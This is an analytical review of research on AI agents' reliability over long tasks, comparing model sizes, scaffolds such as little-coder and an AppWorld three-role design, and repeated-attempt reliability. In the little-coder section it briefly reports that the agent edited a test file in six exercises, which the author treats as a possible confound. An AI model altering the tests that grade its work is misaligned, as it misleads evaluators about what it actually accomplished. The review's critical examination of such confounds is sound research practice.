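In February 2026, Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepting a newer analysis that fitted METR's results with a Weibull curve. The curve's success rate is 0.5^((t/T)^k), where the extra parameter k describes how the hazard changes. If k is 1, the hazard is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people.

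The difference is large for tasks much longer or shorter than the half-life. With k at 0.6, an agent with a one-hour half-life would complete about 20% of four-hour tasks instead of 6%. But the longest tasks it could complete 99% of the time would drop from about 52 seconds to about 3 seconds. METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve and gives a 99% length about 20 times as long, so Ord considers estimates at that level of reliability deeply uncertain.

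A falling curve may also reflect the tasks more than the agents. Suppose the hazard is constant within each task, but half the tasks have a half-life of 10 minutes and half have a half-life of 100 minutes. The agent would complete 56% of 20-minute tasks. A single constant hazard fitted to that figure would give about 6% at 100 minutes, but the mixture gives 25%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the tasks with the longer half-life. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that curves like METR's cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task.

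Zhao's remedy is to run the same task repeatedly. If each task has a constant hazard, the chance of succeeding in both of two independent runs of a 20-minute task equals the chance of succeeding in one run of a 40-minute task. In the mixture above, both chances are 41%. If the hazard falls as a task goes on, the chance of two successes at 20 minutes should equal the chance of one success on a task longer than 40 minutes, or shorter than 40 minutes if the hazard rises.

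Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model in METR's published runs. In the older of two data releases, the results pointed to a rising hazard for five leading models. The newer release was less consistent, and the evidence of a rising hazard disappeared for leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The analysis also assumes that a long task behaves like a short one continued for longer, so a rising hazard could mean that errors build up, or only that difficulty grows faster than the time people need.

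Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested how errors compound in ten open models, five of them small, and concluded that success falls faster than independent errors would predict. Qwen3-30B completed 75.8% of tasks that take a person up to five minutes and 22.2% of those that take 30 to 120 minutes. The researchers treat the long tasks as four times the length of the short ones, so they predict a success rate of 0.758^4, or 33%. But measured by the time a person needs, the long tasks are at least six times as long, and a factor of six gives 19%, slightly below the observed rate. The conclusion therefore depends on how length is measured. Success also rose to 34.3% on tasks of more than two hours, which no simple compounding model predicts.

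In this study, the time a task takes people was a poor guide to the number of steps it involves. Some document tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes needed only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of similar length needed 15 to 25. Across all ten models, the average score for partial completion fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 for document processing. A scaffold that let the model save notes to itself did not improve any model's scores on long tasks.

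### Whether agents recover

The strongest objection to both the compounding formula and the half-life is that mistakes in real tasks are often fixable. A programmer who introduces a bug can find it ten minutes later and lose only time. Chen and colleagues therefore treat independent compounding as a useful baseline rather than an established law. They think the evidence suggests that runs either go well or derail completely.

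*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) sets out a simple model of recovery. With the paper's illustrative values, a sound run has a 3% chance of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an error has a 5% chance per step of failing for good. If runs never recover from errors, about 11% survive 100 steps. If a run with an error has a 10% chance per step of returning to a sound state, about 44% survive, and if that chance is 50%, about 77% do. The agent makes new errors at the same rate in all three cases, so a scaffold could help a great deal on a long task just by exposing mistakes early.

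How often agents recover from a mistake varies widely with the kind of task. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs on software, computer-use and science tasks, mostly by models much larger than 40 billion parameters. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs overall, 72% in software engineering and 19% in computer use. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, because failing tests and error messages expose coding mistakes that the agent would miss by reasoning alone.

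Errors also clustered. In software engineering, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but task difficulty would produce some of it too, since an agent that reaches a hard part is likely to get several steps wrong in a row. Only an experiment that plants errors, like the one with the running sum, can separate the two effects.

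Small models appear to recover less often, though no study here compares sizes directly. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B made at least one error in 79% of runs on one benchmark of multi-turn tool use and 96% on another. The model recovered from about 19% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in only 14% of the runs with errors. A different language model judged which steps were wrong. *ReflectPO* counted recovery step by step, whereas Rahman and colleagues counted it by whether the agent finally solved the task.

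A small model can still help find mistakes in long runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model, Scout, on runs in which people had marked the mistaken steps. Scout found the first mistake in a run more often than much larger general-purpose models, the best of which found it less than a third of the time. When Scout chose among several complete runs by a larger agent, success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. On software repository repairs, it rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

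## Search and coding tasks sorted by the time people need

The running sum got longer without getting harder, which is rare in real tasks. To study model size on more realistic work, Alazraki and colleagues tested Qwen3 agents with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters on 354 search tasks and 399 coding tasks. The tasks, from their benchmark HST-Bench (for "human solution time"), are sorted by how long people took to solve them, from a few seconds to an hour. The 4B agent solved nearly as many of the shortest tasks as the 32B agent, but far fewer of the longest.

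### Timing the people and running the agents

For most tasks, at least three people with degrees in computer science or a related field timed themselves. They started a stopwatch after reading the question and worked as fast as they could with a search engine or a code editor, but without a language model. In an example from their instructions, finding out whether *Titanic* or *Clueless* came out first takes 17 seconds. The researchers discarded wrong answers and outliers, then averaged the rest. The times for LeetCode's hard problems come instead from published estimates, which the researchers checked on eight problems.

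All four agents used the same software and prompts, with up to 100 steps and an hour for each task. They could run Python code and query a separate web-search agent. Each agent made one attempt per task with greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token. GPT-4o graded the result against a reference answer.

| Time people need | Main source of search tasks | 32B agent, search (%) | Main source of coding tasks | 32B agent, coding (%) |
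|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 seconds | Single-fact questions | 87.5 | Multiple-choice questions | 95.0 |
| 6 to 30 seconds | HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 87.5 | MBPP (short Python exercises) | 79.7 |
| 30 seconds to 2.5 minutes | HotpotQA | 68.8 | MBPP | 67.5 |
| 2.5 to 12.5 minutes | GAIA | 32.9 | LeetCode, medium | 27.2 |
| 12.5 to 60 minutes | Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions) | 12.5 | LeetCode, hard | 22.8 |

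On the shortest tasks, the 4B agent's score was about 87% of the 32B agent's in search and 92% in coding. On the longest tasks, the ratio was 25% in search and 17% in coding. These ratios imply that the 4B agent solved one of the 32 longest search tasks and the 32B agent solved four. On the 79 longest coding tasks, the 4B agent solved three and the 32B agent solved 18.

In percentage points, however, the search gap shrank slightly, from about 11 on the shortest tasks to 9 on the longest, because the 32B agent also failed nearly all of the longest tasks. The 9-point gap is a difference of three tasks out of 32, which could easily be chance. The coding result is much stronger because the gap grew from about 7 points to 19 and was measured on more tasks.

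Alazraki and colleagues found that larger agents finished the short tasks in fewer tokens, which could offset their higher price per token. On the long tasks, every agent used more tokens, and the larger agents often used at least as many as the smaller ones. At the study's estimated prices of $0.05 per million tokens for the 4B agent and $0.36 for the 32B agent, seven attempts by the 4B agent would cost about as much as one by the 32B agent if each attempt used the same number of tokens.

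With seven attempts per task, the 4B agent might match the 32B agent on the longest coding tasks. If it had the same 3-in-79 chance on each task, it would have about a 24% chance of solving a given task at least once in seven tries, slightly better than the 32B agent's 22.8%. If it could solve only the same three tasks, more attempts would add nothing. One greedy run per task can't distinguish these cases, and a system would still need tests to pick out the successes.

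### Long tasks or hard problems

In the table, the source of the tasks changes along with their length. The 32B agent's coding score fell by 40 points from short exercises to LeetCode problems, but by only 4 points from medium to hard LeetCode problems. People need roughly five times as long for the hard problems as for the medium ones, so if errors simply compounded with human time, the 27.2% score on medium problems would have fallen to its fifth power, or about 0.15%, on hard ones.

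A LeetCode problem can take a person an hour and still need only a short program. One such problem in HST-Bench gives a list of up to 100,000 numbers and links any two whose least common multiple is no greater than a given limit. The program must count the separate groups. Checking every pair would be far too slow, but a programmer who notices that each number can be linked through its multiples can solve the problem with standard methods. The 14B agent used this idea in its plan and succeeded. The 32B agent skipped the plan, wrote a more complicated program and failed.

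Such problems are hard, but they require few dependent steps, and tests can check the result. They closely resemble the problems on which repeated attempts and search help small models most. The 4B agent's low score on them shows what it can do in one attempt, but is weak evidence about whether a scaffold could help. Training also matters, since the smaller VibeThinker-3B did very well in recent LeetCode contests, though contests mix easier problems with hard ones.

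The longest search tasks have a similar problem. All 32 are chemistry and biology questions from Humanity's Last Exam, and computing graduates set the human times. One HST-Bench question from this source asks which limb would lose more sensation after a stroke at the tip of a particular artery. A neurologist might answer it in seconds, while a programmer would have to read up on anatomy first. The time people need partly reflects what they already know, and small models tend to know less than large ones. GAIA questions often need several searches, so they are probably the part of the benchmark closest to long tasks in which each step depends on earlier ones.

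The format also affects the shortest coding tasks, which are all multiple-choice. The sample questions offer two or three options, so an agent would get a third to a half of them right by guessing. This makes the 4B agent look closer to the 32B agent than it would if both had to write code.

Alazraki and colleagues tested a single model family so that differences in training wouldn't be mistaken for differences in size, but other families might not show the same pattern. They also ran every agent with the environment's default settings and did not adapt the prompts, tools or memory to the smaller models. The coding scores are somewhat less certain because GPT-4o judged whether each program was equivalent to the reference solution, which is difficult for complex algorithms. Anyone who can download the 4B model can usually download the 32B model too.

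### An hour compared with METR's time horizons

Leading models now complete tasks much longer than any in HST-Bench. METR's time horizons measure task length by the time a person would need, which differs from how long an agent can work unattended (*The Customer Is the Builder*, 2026). *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the time horizon of GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 4 minutes. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, though METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

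Alazraki and colleagues did not calculate time horizons, but their results allow a rough estimate. The 32B agent's score fell from just under 70% to about 30% between the third and fourth rows of the table, in both search and coding. Interpolating between the midpoints of those rows' time ranges on a logarithmic scale gives a 50% horizon of two to three minutes.

This figure can't be compared directly with METR's. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) fits the same kind of horizon to mathematical programming puzzles and warns that such horizons depend on the type of task and on the people who set the times. Small models' results vary accordingly. For example, Qwen3-30B's success rates in Khanal and colleagues' experiments suggest a longer horizon on those tasks than the 32B agent had on HST-Bench.

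Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty for AI on METR's tasks. METR's usual method assumes that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian dropped that assumption and refitted the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 software tasks. Difficulty barely rose across tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Improving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than improving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

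Most of the time range covered by the two longest groups in HST-Bench falls within that flat region. If coding tasks in general behave like METR's, the sharp drop at 2.5 minutes comes more from the switch to LeetCode than from the extra minutes. In that case, results on tasks of up to an hour also don't reliably predict results on tasks that take a day, where difficulty for AI rises again with the time people need.

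### An auction among the four agents

Alazraki and colleagues also tested whether the four agents could do better together than the 32B agent alone. Their system, Strategy Auctions for Workload Efficiency (SALE), works like a marketplace for freelancers:

1. Each agent bids for a task by writing a short plan.
2. The system estimates the cost of each bid by multiplying the agent's price per token by the length of its plan, since longer plans tend to lead to longer runs.
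3. All four agents score every plan from 0 to 5, including their own. The system combines these scores with the plan's entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its wording is, to estimate the bid's value.
4. The bid with the lowest cost minus value becomes the provisional winner.
5. Any agent cheaper than the provisional winner can revise its plan. To help, the system shows it pairs of losing and winning plans from up to eight similar past tasks.
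6. If a revised plan beats the provisional winner, it takes over. The agent with the winning plan then carries out the task.

The system stores the bids from each auction for later use. A set of 156 separate tasks determines how much weight each part of the cost and value receives. The whole auction uses about a thousand tokens or fewer on average, while the task itself uses tens of thousands to millions.

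SALE solved 67.3% of the search tasks and 61.1% of the coding tasks, while the 32B agent alone solved 63.8% and 58.4%. Within SALE, the 32B agent carried out only about 35% of the search tasks and 60% of the coding tasks, which cut the average price per token by 42% and 25%. On the longest tasks, SALE raised the score from 12.5% to 16.3% in search and from 22.8% to 26.1% in coding. Only 32 search tasks were that long, so the search gain is about one more task solved. The paper's significance tests account for the order of the tasks, but not for chance in which tasks the benchmark includes.

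The group can beat its largest member because the agents fail on different tasks. The 32B agent sometimes answered from memory when it should have searched, or overcomplicated a simple question. When asked how many studio albums the singer Mercedes Sosa released between 2000 and 2009, it planned to look up when she died and exclude albums released after her death. The 8B agent planned to list the albums and count them, and got the answer right.

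A perfect router, which always chose an agent that would succeed if there was one, would have solved 25.0% of the longest search tasks and 34.2% of the longest coding tasks. The 32B agent had failed half of the search tasks and a third of the coding tasks that this router would have solved. Some of this advantage may come from having four different attempts at each task, and the study did not test four varied attempts by the 32B agent.

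The auction does not make the small agents good at hard tasks. A rival routing method that relied almost entirely on the cheapest agents solved only 6.3% of the longest coding tasks. When Alazraki and colleagues let each agent score only its own plans, SALE chose small agents much more often, evidently because they rated their own plans too highly. Its score on those tasks fell to 10.4%, less than half of what the 32B agent scored alone.

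They were better at judging one another's plans. SALE scored 65.7% in search and 59.0% in coding with the 4B agent as the only judge, and 65.1% and 60.0% with the 32B agent as the only judge. A small model can therefore help choose an agent for a task it could not do itself.

The memory of past auctions helped only slightly, raising the overall score by about one point in each domain and lowering the average price in search. The 4B agent's share of the search tasks rose from 3.7% early in the test to 11.1% by the end. But the memory counts a plan as a winner if it won its auction, whether or not it solved the task. The rising share shows that the agent learned to write more competitive bids, which is weaker evidence that the memory helps than a rise in the agent's success rate would be.

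### Fast tools and slow tools

Small models are also faster, which matters when an agent has a deadline. If a model takes g seconds to decide on a step and its tools take d seconds to respond, it can take T / (g + d) steps in T seconds. For example, if a small model decides in 1 second, a large one decides in 4, and tools respond instantly, the small model can take 120 steps in two minutes and the large one 30. If the tools take 50 seconds to respond at each step, each model can complete only two steps in that time.

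In *Timely Machine*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this trade-off with four text adventure games, in which a model types commands to explore a world and earn points. They fine-tuned six Qwen3 models, from 0.6B to 32B, on the same examples. The models then played on identical hardware under time limits, with either no tool delay or a delay of about 2, 10 or 50 seconds.

With no delay and a limit of 50 to 120 seconds, the 8B model scored higher than the 14B and 32B models on the game *Detective*, and the 32B model had no clear advantage on the other three games. With 50-second delays, the 32B model scored highest on all four. In a separate test, Ma and colleagues set each model's time limit by its own speed, so that all could take a similar number of steps. The standard 32B model then outscored the standard 8B model on every game, which supports the explanation that the smaller model's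 advantage came from taking more steps.

The smallest models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, were faster but trailed the larger ones at every delay. Quick feedback may help more in these games than in most work, because a player can try many commands and watch the score change.

Ma and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to teach the 8B model to manage its time. On *Zork1*, the trained model averaged 27.5, compared with 2.3 for the standard 8B model and 14.4 for the standard 32B model. But all four test games were among the 16 used for training, so the model may have learned those games as well as a general skill.

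More time also helped much less on a second kind of task, in which the models wrote programs to train small machine-learning systems. The first few versions of the program often determined the final score, and longer time limits made little difference.

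## Two scaffolds built for small models: coding exercises and everyday apps

Alazraki and colleagues did not adapt their software to the smaller agents. Most agent software is built for models that can keep to a plan, call tools in the right format and notice when they have broken something. A small model may therefore fail at tasks it could complete in a different scaffold. Two projects from 2026 tested this idea, each by building a scaffold around the weaknesses of one small model without retraining it. One raised the share of short programming exercises solved from 19% to 46%. The other, McClendon and colleagues' AppWorld scaffold, added only 3.5 percentage points.

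### How little-coder works

*Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent* (Itay Inbar, 2026) describes a scaffold called little-coder. It runs Qwen3.5-9B, compressed to about 6.6 gigabytes, on a laptop. Inbar tested it on Aider Polyglot, a set of 225 programming exercises in six languages, each with unit tests. An agent gets two attempts at each exercise and sees the output of the failing tests before the second.

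For comparison, Inbar ran the same compressed model in Aider, the coding tool that gives the benchmark its name. Aider has the model write a complete file, runs the tests and allows one more try. In little-coder, the model works in a loop of up to 20 turns, searching for, reading and editing files.

One feature, the write guard, protects code that already works. The file-writing tool rejects attempts to overwrite an existing file and returns an error that directs the model to the editing tool. A model whose program passes nine of ten tests then has to edit the faulty lines and can't replace the whole program with a worse version. The guard blocked at least one rewrite in about 57% of exercises, though some of those rewrites may have been harmless, such as attempts to fill in an empty starter file.

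Another feature limits reasoning to 2,048 tokens at a time. When the model reaches the limit, the software stops it and puts the unfinished reasoning back into the context. It then repeats the request with thinking turned off, so the model has to start writing code. This happened 0.9 times per exercise on average.

The scaffold also repairs malformed tool calls. An agent's software normally acts on a call only if it names a real tool and follows an exact format. A small model may choose the right tool and file but write the call as ordinary text, and then nothing happens. Little-coder converts such calls to the proper format. It also catches empty replies, invented tool names and loops in which the model repeats a failed approach. It gives the model short notes on tools and algorithms only when they seem relevant, using at most about 500 tokens per turn.

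### What explains the gain

Aider solved 43 of the 225 exercises, or 19.11%. Little-coder solved 101 in one run and 104 in another, an average of 45.56%. In the run with 101, it solved 69 that Aider had failed and failed 11 that Aider had solved. Chance can't plausibly explain a split of 69 to 11, so the scaffold made a difference.

Inbar did not switch the scaffold's features off one at a time, so it is harder to say which of them raised the score. Inbar acknowledges that counting how often each feature acted does not measure how much it helped. The retry is not the main reason, because Aider had one too, and little-coder scored 37.6% on first attempts alone, about twice what Aider scored with two attempts.

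However, Aider called the model at most twice per exercise. Going by Inbar's timings, a full run took about 22 hours with little-coder and less than 16 with Aider. Any agent that can work on a file over many turns might have beaten Aider, even without features for small models. A better control would have been an ordinary multi-turn agent running the same model.

Little-coder may also have had more information than Aider provides. Its agent edited a test file in six exercises, so it evidently had access to the tests. Inbar inspected the two of these exercises that passed and found only harmless changes, such as a deleted comment. But if the agent also read or ran the tests during its first attempt, it had feedback that Aider gives only after a failed attempt.

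With little-coder, the small model scored higher than several much larger models listed on Aider's public leaderboard, including the 120-billion-parameter gpt-oss-120b. Those models ran in Aider, so only the small model had the better scaffold. The developer also tested his own software alone, and the report was not peer reviewed.

### Longer tasks at the command line

Inbar later tested little-coder on longer tasks. The project's own page, *little-coder* (Inbar, 2026), reports that the same 9B model scored 9.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Each task in that benchmark consists of an instruction, an isolated computer environment and a test script, and the model must plan its own steps (Epoch AI, *Terminal-Bench*). Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 35 billion total parameters and about 3 billion active ones, scored 24.6% with little-coder, compared with 78.67% on the Aider exercises. On GAIA, it answered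 60.4% of the questions at the easiest level, 37.2% at the middle level and 7.7% at the hardest.

These scores fall steeply as tasks become longer and harder, but they don't show whether the scaffold's benefit falls too. Inbar would have had to run the same models on the same tasks in another scaffold to find that out.

*Tmax* (Ivison, Yin and colleagues, 2026) provides a partial comparison. Qwen3.5-9B scored 21.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in the paper's plain scaffold, more than twice its score in little-coder. Part of the difference may come from equipment, because the benchmark's time limits penalise slow computers, and Inbar ran a compressed model on a laptop while Ivison and colleagues used a data-centre graphics card. Little-coder's features for short exercises could also hurt performance on longer tasks. Inbar plans to re-examine how its reasoning limit behaves on long tasks.

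Ivison and colleagues also ran the unmodified Qwen3.5-9B in four scaffolds on Terminal-Bench Lite, an easier set of command-line tasks. It scored 49.4% in their own scaffold, 44.9% in mini-SWE-agent, 37.9% in Terminus-2 and 29.0% in OpenHands. Changing only the scaffold moved a small model's score by about 20 points on multi-step work, which suggests that scaffolds matter for more than short puzzles.

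They blame the low score in Terminus-2 on its tool format. The model has to send raw keystrokes, including the Enter key at the end of each command, and small models often get such formats wrong. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, a stronger model, lost only about 5 points when switched to Terminus-2, a difference close to the margin of error.

However, FriendliAI's *FACET-Terminal-Qwen3.5-9B* page lists the untrained Qwen3.5-9B at 27.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in Terminus-2, higher than the 20.5% that Ivison and colleagues measured in their simpler scaffold. Differences in hardware, settings and time limits can evidently outweigh the choice of scaffold. Both scores are far below those of the top five entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, which are dated May and June 2026 and range from 78% to 83%.

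### One model in three roles

The second project concerned AppWorld, where an agent writes short pieces of code to operate nine simulated apps with a total of 457 functions. A task might be to pay a friend back for dinner. The agent would have to log in to the messaging app, find the amount, log in to the payment app and send the money. Each login returns an access token, a string of characters that the agent must include in later calls.

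McClendon and colleagues first looked at how Qwen3-8B failed without help. In one common sequence, the model called a function without first reading its documentation, contrary to its instructions, and the call failed because an argument had the wrong name. The model then tried other names until the errors filled its context, and it lost track of the access tokens it had obtained earlier. It logged in again, used up more context and got stuck in a loop.

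Their scaffold uses the same model in three roles:

1. When the history passes about 6,000 tokens, a summariser condenses the middle of it. It has to copy access tokens and similar details exactly.
2. The main agent reads the condensed history and writes the next piece of code.
3. A corrector checks that code before it runs. It sees the code, the documentation for the functions that the code uses and the last result if the previous step failed, but not the rest of the history.

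Hiding the history from the corrector is meant to prevent self-conditioning.

McClendon and colleagues tested the model at full precision with a 12,000-token context limit, and in a compressed form that left room for about 32,000 tokens on the same graphics card. Their percentages correspond to these numbers of completed tasks.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Full precision, no scaffold | Full precision, scaffold | Compressed, no scaffold | Compressed, corrector only | Compressed, scaffold |
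|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 57 | 9 | 15 | 3 | 7 | 8 |
| 2 | 48 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 (hardest) | 63 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 168 | 9 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 10 |

At full precision, the model completed six more tasks with the scaffold than without it, all at the easiest level. It completed none of the 111 harder tasks either way. The gain of six is only borderline evidence of a real improvement. McClendon and colleagues report only the totals, which don't show how many individual tasks the scaffold gained and lost. If it gained six and lost none, chance would produce a difference that lopsided about 3% of the time, and if it gained seven and lost one, 7% of the time.

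They point out that the scaffolded model scored higher than DeepSeek-Coder 33B, which completed 7.1% of the tasks in AppWorld's original evaluation. The lead, 15 tasks to 12, is not statistically significant, as they acknowledge. The 33B model also had no such scaffold.

The compressed model did worse than the full-precision one even though it could use more context. McClendon and colleagues take this as a sign that precision matters more than context length on these tasks. But the gap was only four or five tasks, and precision and context changed together.

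Most of the gain in the compressed runs came from the corrector, which added three completed tasks. The summariser then added two more. At the middle level it doubled the score, but only from one task to two. At the hardest level, the corrector sometimes invented placeholder access tokens because it couldn't see the real ones. The researchers link this to the drop from one completed task to none, but a difference of one task is too small to confirm the link.

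The experiment also does not show whether a separate corrector is needed. The scaffold automatically gives the corrector the documentation that the unaided model often failed to look up. McClendon and colleagues did not test putting the same pages in the main agent's prompt, which might have prevented many of the same errors with fewer calls to the model.

### Which failures the scaffold repaired

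An agent fails mechanically when it means to pay a friend but gives the payment function an argument with the wrong name. Paying the wrong friend because it never checked who bought dinner is a planning failure. McClendon and colleagues had GPT-4o assign one main cause to every failed task. These are the counts for the compressed model.

| Main cause of failure | Without scaffold | With scaffold |
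|---|---|---|
| Logins and access tokens | 46 | 43 |
| Reasoning or planning | 43 | 54 |
| Wrong arguments in a call | 29 | 15 |
| Missing call or wrong function name | 13 | 17 |
| Loops, formatting, incomplete lists, context limits and software errors | 8 | 10 |
| Other | 24 | 19 |
| All failed tasks | 163 | 158 |

The corrector cut failures from wrong arguments by 14, or almost half, but the agent completed only five more tasks, and planning failures rose by 11. McClendon and colleagues think the mechanical errors had been hiding the planning errors, because an agent whose calls all fail never gets far enough to make one, such as choosing the wrong friend. If they are right, repairing tool calls has limited value for a model that can't plan the task.

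That explanation is plausible, but the counts can't confirm it. No person checked GPT-4o's labels, and a task often fails for several connected reasons. The scaffold could also have caused some of the new failures, for instance by leaving a necessary detail out of a summary.

Login failures hardly changed, even though the summariser was supposed to preserve access tokens, and at the middle level of difficulty they rose from 11 to 15. The team also built a separate component to manage credentials, but dropped it when it brought no overall improvement. Tracking a token seems easy for ordinary software, so a better design might still succeed. Even with the scaffold, over half of the failures were mechanical, counting every category except planning and "other". The experiment therefore doesn't show how well this model would do if its tools worked perfectly.

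The paper describes the failure analysis as covering AppWorld's training tasks, but its tables label the failures as coming from the test tasks. If the researchers designed the scaffold around failures on the test tasks, its score may be slightly too high.

Little-coder's remaining failures also had several causes. In some exercises, the agent tried one idea after another until it ran out of turns. In Rust, and to a lesser extent Go, it used many of its turns getting programs to compile. The model failed a few exercises, such as the logic puzzle zebra-puzzle, in most languages with both little-coder and Aider. Inbar attributes these failures to the model's limits.

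Small models can use tools well when the task is short and the instructions are explicit. *HEPToolBench 1.2* (2026) tests how well models operate particle-physics software. For its 20 main tasks, it gives them a formal description of each tool's arguments. Qwen3-14B and gpt-oss-20b each passed 14 tasks, as did OpenAI's larger GPT-4.1, but the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.2 passed only eight. Many of the tool errors in AppWorld may therefore come from missing documentation and a crowded context, both of which a scaffold can address.

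### Comparing the two gains

| | little-coder | Three roles, full precision | Three roles, compressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3.5-9B, compressed | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
| Context limit | about 32,000 tokens | 12,000 tokens | about 32,000 tokens |
| Score without the new scaffold | 19.1% | 5.4% | 3.0% |
| Score with it | 45.6% | 8.9% | 5.9% |
| Gain in points | 26.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Gain as a ratio | 2.4 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
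| Net reduction in failures | 33% | 4% | 3% |

Little-coder's gain in percentage points is seven to nine times as large as the three-role scaffold's, though the two gains look similar as ratios. The ratios are misleading because little-coder eliminated about a third of the failures on its benchmark, while the three-role scaffold eliminated about one in 25 (last row).

The gain was large on short exercises that have tests and small on long tasks that don't, as sceptics would expect. But the models differed greatly in ability despite their similar size. Using the same scaffold for both, Ivison and colleagues measured 49.4% on Terminal-Bench Lite for Qwen3.5-9B and 5.0% for Qwen3-8B, which is a generation older. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the scores were 21.0% and 0.9%. A scaffold that repairs the format of a call can't help much if the model rarely chooses the right call. Qwen3.5-9B might have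 gained far more than 3.5 points from the three-role scaffold.

The starting points also differed. Inbar's baseline gave the model two calls per exercise, so little-coder's gain includes any benefit from working over many turns. The AppWorld baseline was already a multi-turn agent that saw the result of each action, so McClendon and colleagues measured only what their additions contributed.

The benchmarks also differ in the feedback they give. Unit tests can expose a wrong program, but in AppWorld a well-formed payment to the wrong person succeeds. Either scaffold's gain could therefore depend on the feedback as much as on the number of steps. Running both models in both scaffolds on both benchmarks would help separate these explanations, but neither project did so.

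### One agent or several

The three-role scaffold always calls its roles in the same order. A more ambitious design has several specialized agents and a router that sends each request to one of them. *Rethinking Scale* (Wang, 2026) compared open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters in three settings: answering directly, working as a single agent with tools, and working in a team with a router.

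Step-by-step reasoning and tools substantially improved the models' results. The single agent offered the best balance of performance and cost, while the team added overhead for only limited further gains. One likely reason is that a small model also has to coordinate the team, and each handover can fail. Wang's result applies to teams with routers, and doesn't rule out benefits from a fixed check like the corrector in AppWorld.

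### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that pays bills has to get them right every time, and one successful run is weak evidence that it will. Researchers measure this reliability with pass^k, the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed. An agent that succeeds on 90% of attempts at a task has a pass^20 of about 12%.

Inbar's two runs give a rough measure of little-coder's consistency. The outcome was the same in both runs for 79.1% of the exercises. Together with the average score of about 46%, this implies that little-coder solved 79 exercises (35%) both times and 126 (56%) at least once. McClendon and colleagues ran each AppWorld task only once per configuration, so their results don't measure consistency.

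*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested agents 20 times on each of 507 business workflows, in which actions change stored records. Qwen3.8-27B, a small model, succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 86.79%. But its estimated rate of succeeding on all 20 attempts (pass^20) was only 10.93%, compared with 22.00% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 47.53% for Claude Opus 5, the most consistent model. To turn the small model's occasional successes into reliable ones, a scaffold would need to recognise a failed attempt and undo its changes before trying again.

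Even the consistent models failed often, and size was not the only factor. Kimi K3, a leading open-weight model, succeeded at least once on 93.89% of the tasks, more than any other model tested, but its pass^20 was only 17.60%.

Repeated attempts also helped small models at the command line. *Blind Spots* (2026) gave models 32 attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench Lite. The share of tasks that Qwen3.5-9B solved at least once was 43 percentage points higher than its single-attempt score, compared with a 19-point gain for the larger GLM-5.2. Each attempt started in a fresh environment, and the benchmark's verifier identified which attempts succeeded. Outside a benchmark, a user would have to provide the fresh environments and a way to check the results.

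A scaffold can raise the chance of an occasional success without making a model more dependable. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) tested six models on 17 tasks in finite element analysis, a method for simulating physical structures. Compared with writing the program in one go, a simple agent loop raised the chance of at least one success in three attempts for all six models, but raised the chance of succeeding in all three for only four.

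A scaffold could also treat disagreement between repeated runs as a sign to ask a person for help. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, compared which tools agents chose, in what order and with what arguments when they repeated the same task, and proposes agreement between runs as a measure of reliability that needs no answer key. However, an agent may make the same mistake every time, and agreement would not reveal it. Training addresses inconsistency more directly. *User-Oriented Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation with Tool Use at scale* (2026) reports that models trained on its tool-use conversations had higher pass^k scores. In domains where the agent had to keep track of more changes, the scores held up best as k increased.

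## Repairing software repositories: retraining and repeated attempts

Little-coder and the AppWorld scaffold left the model's parameters unchanged. Retraining small models on agentic work has produced larger gains, at least on software repairs. In *SWE-Master*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to real programs, from 6.2% to 61.4%. With eight attempts at each problem and a second model to choose among them, it solved 70.8% of the problems. A lack of training therefore explains much of what looked like a limit of size on these tasks, although larger models still do better with the same training.

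### What SWE-bench Verified tests

The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives a project's files and a bug report or feature request, and has to change the code. It can search and edit files, run commands and write its own tests. Hidden tests then check the result. Some of these tests fail on the original code and should pass after the repair. Others already pass and should keep passing, which catches repairs that break something else. A problem counts as solved only if every test passes.

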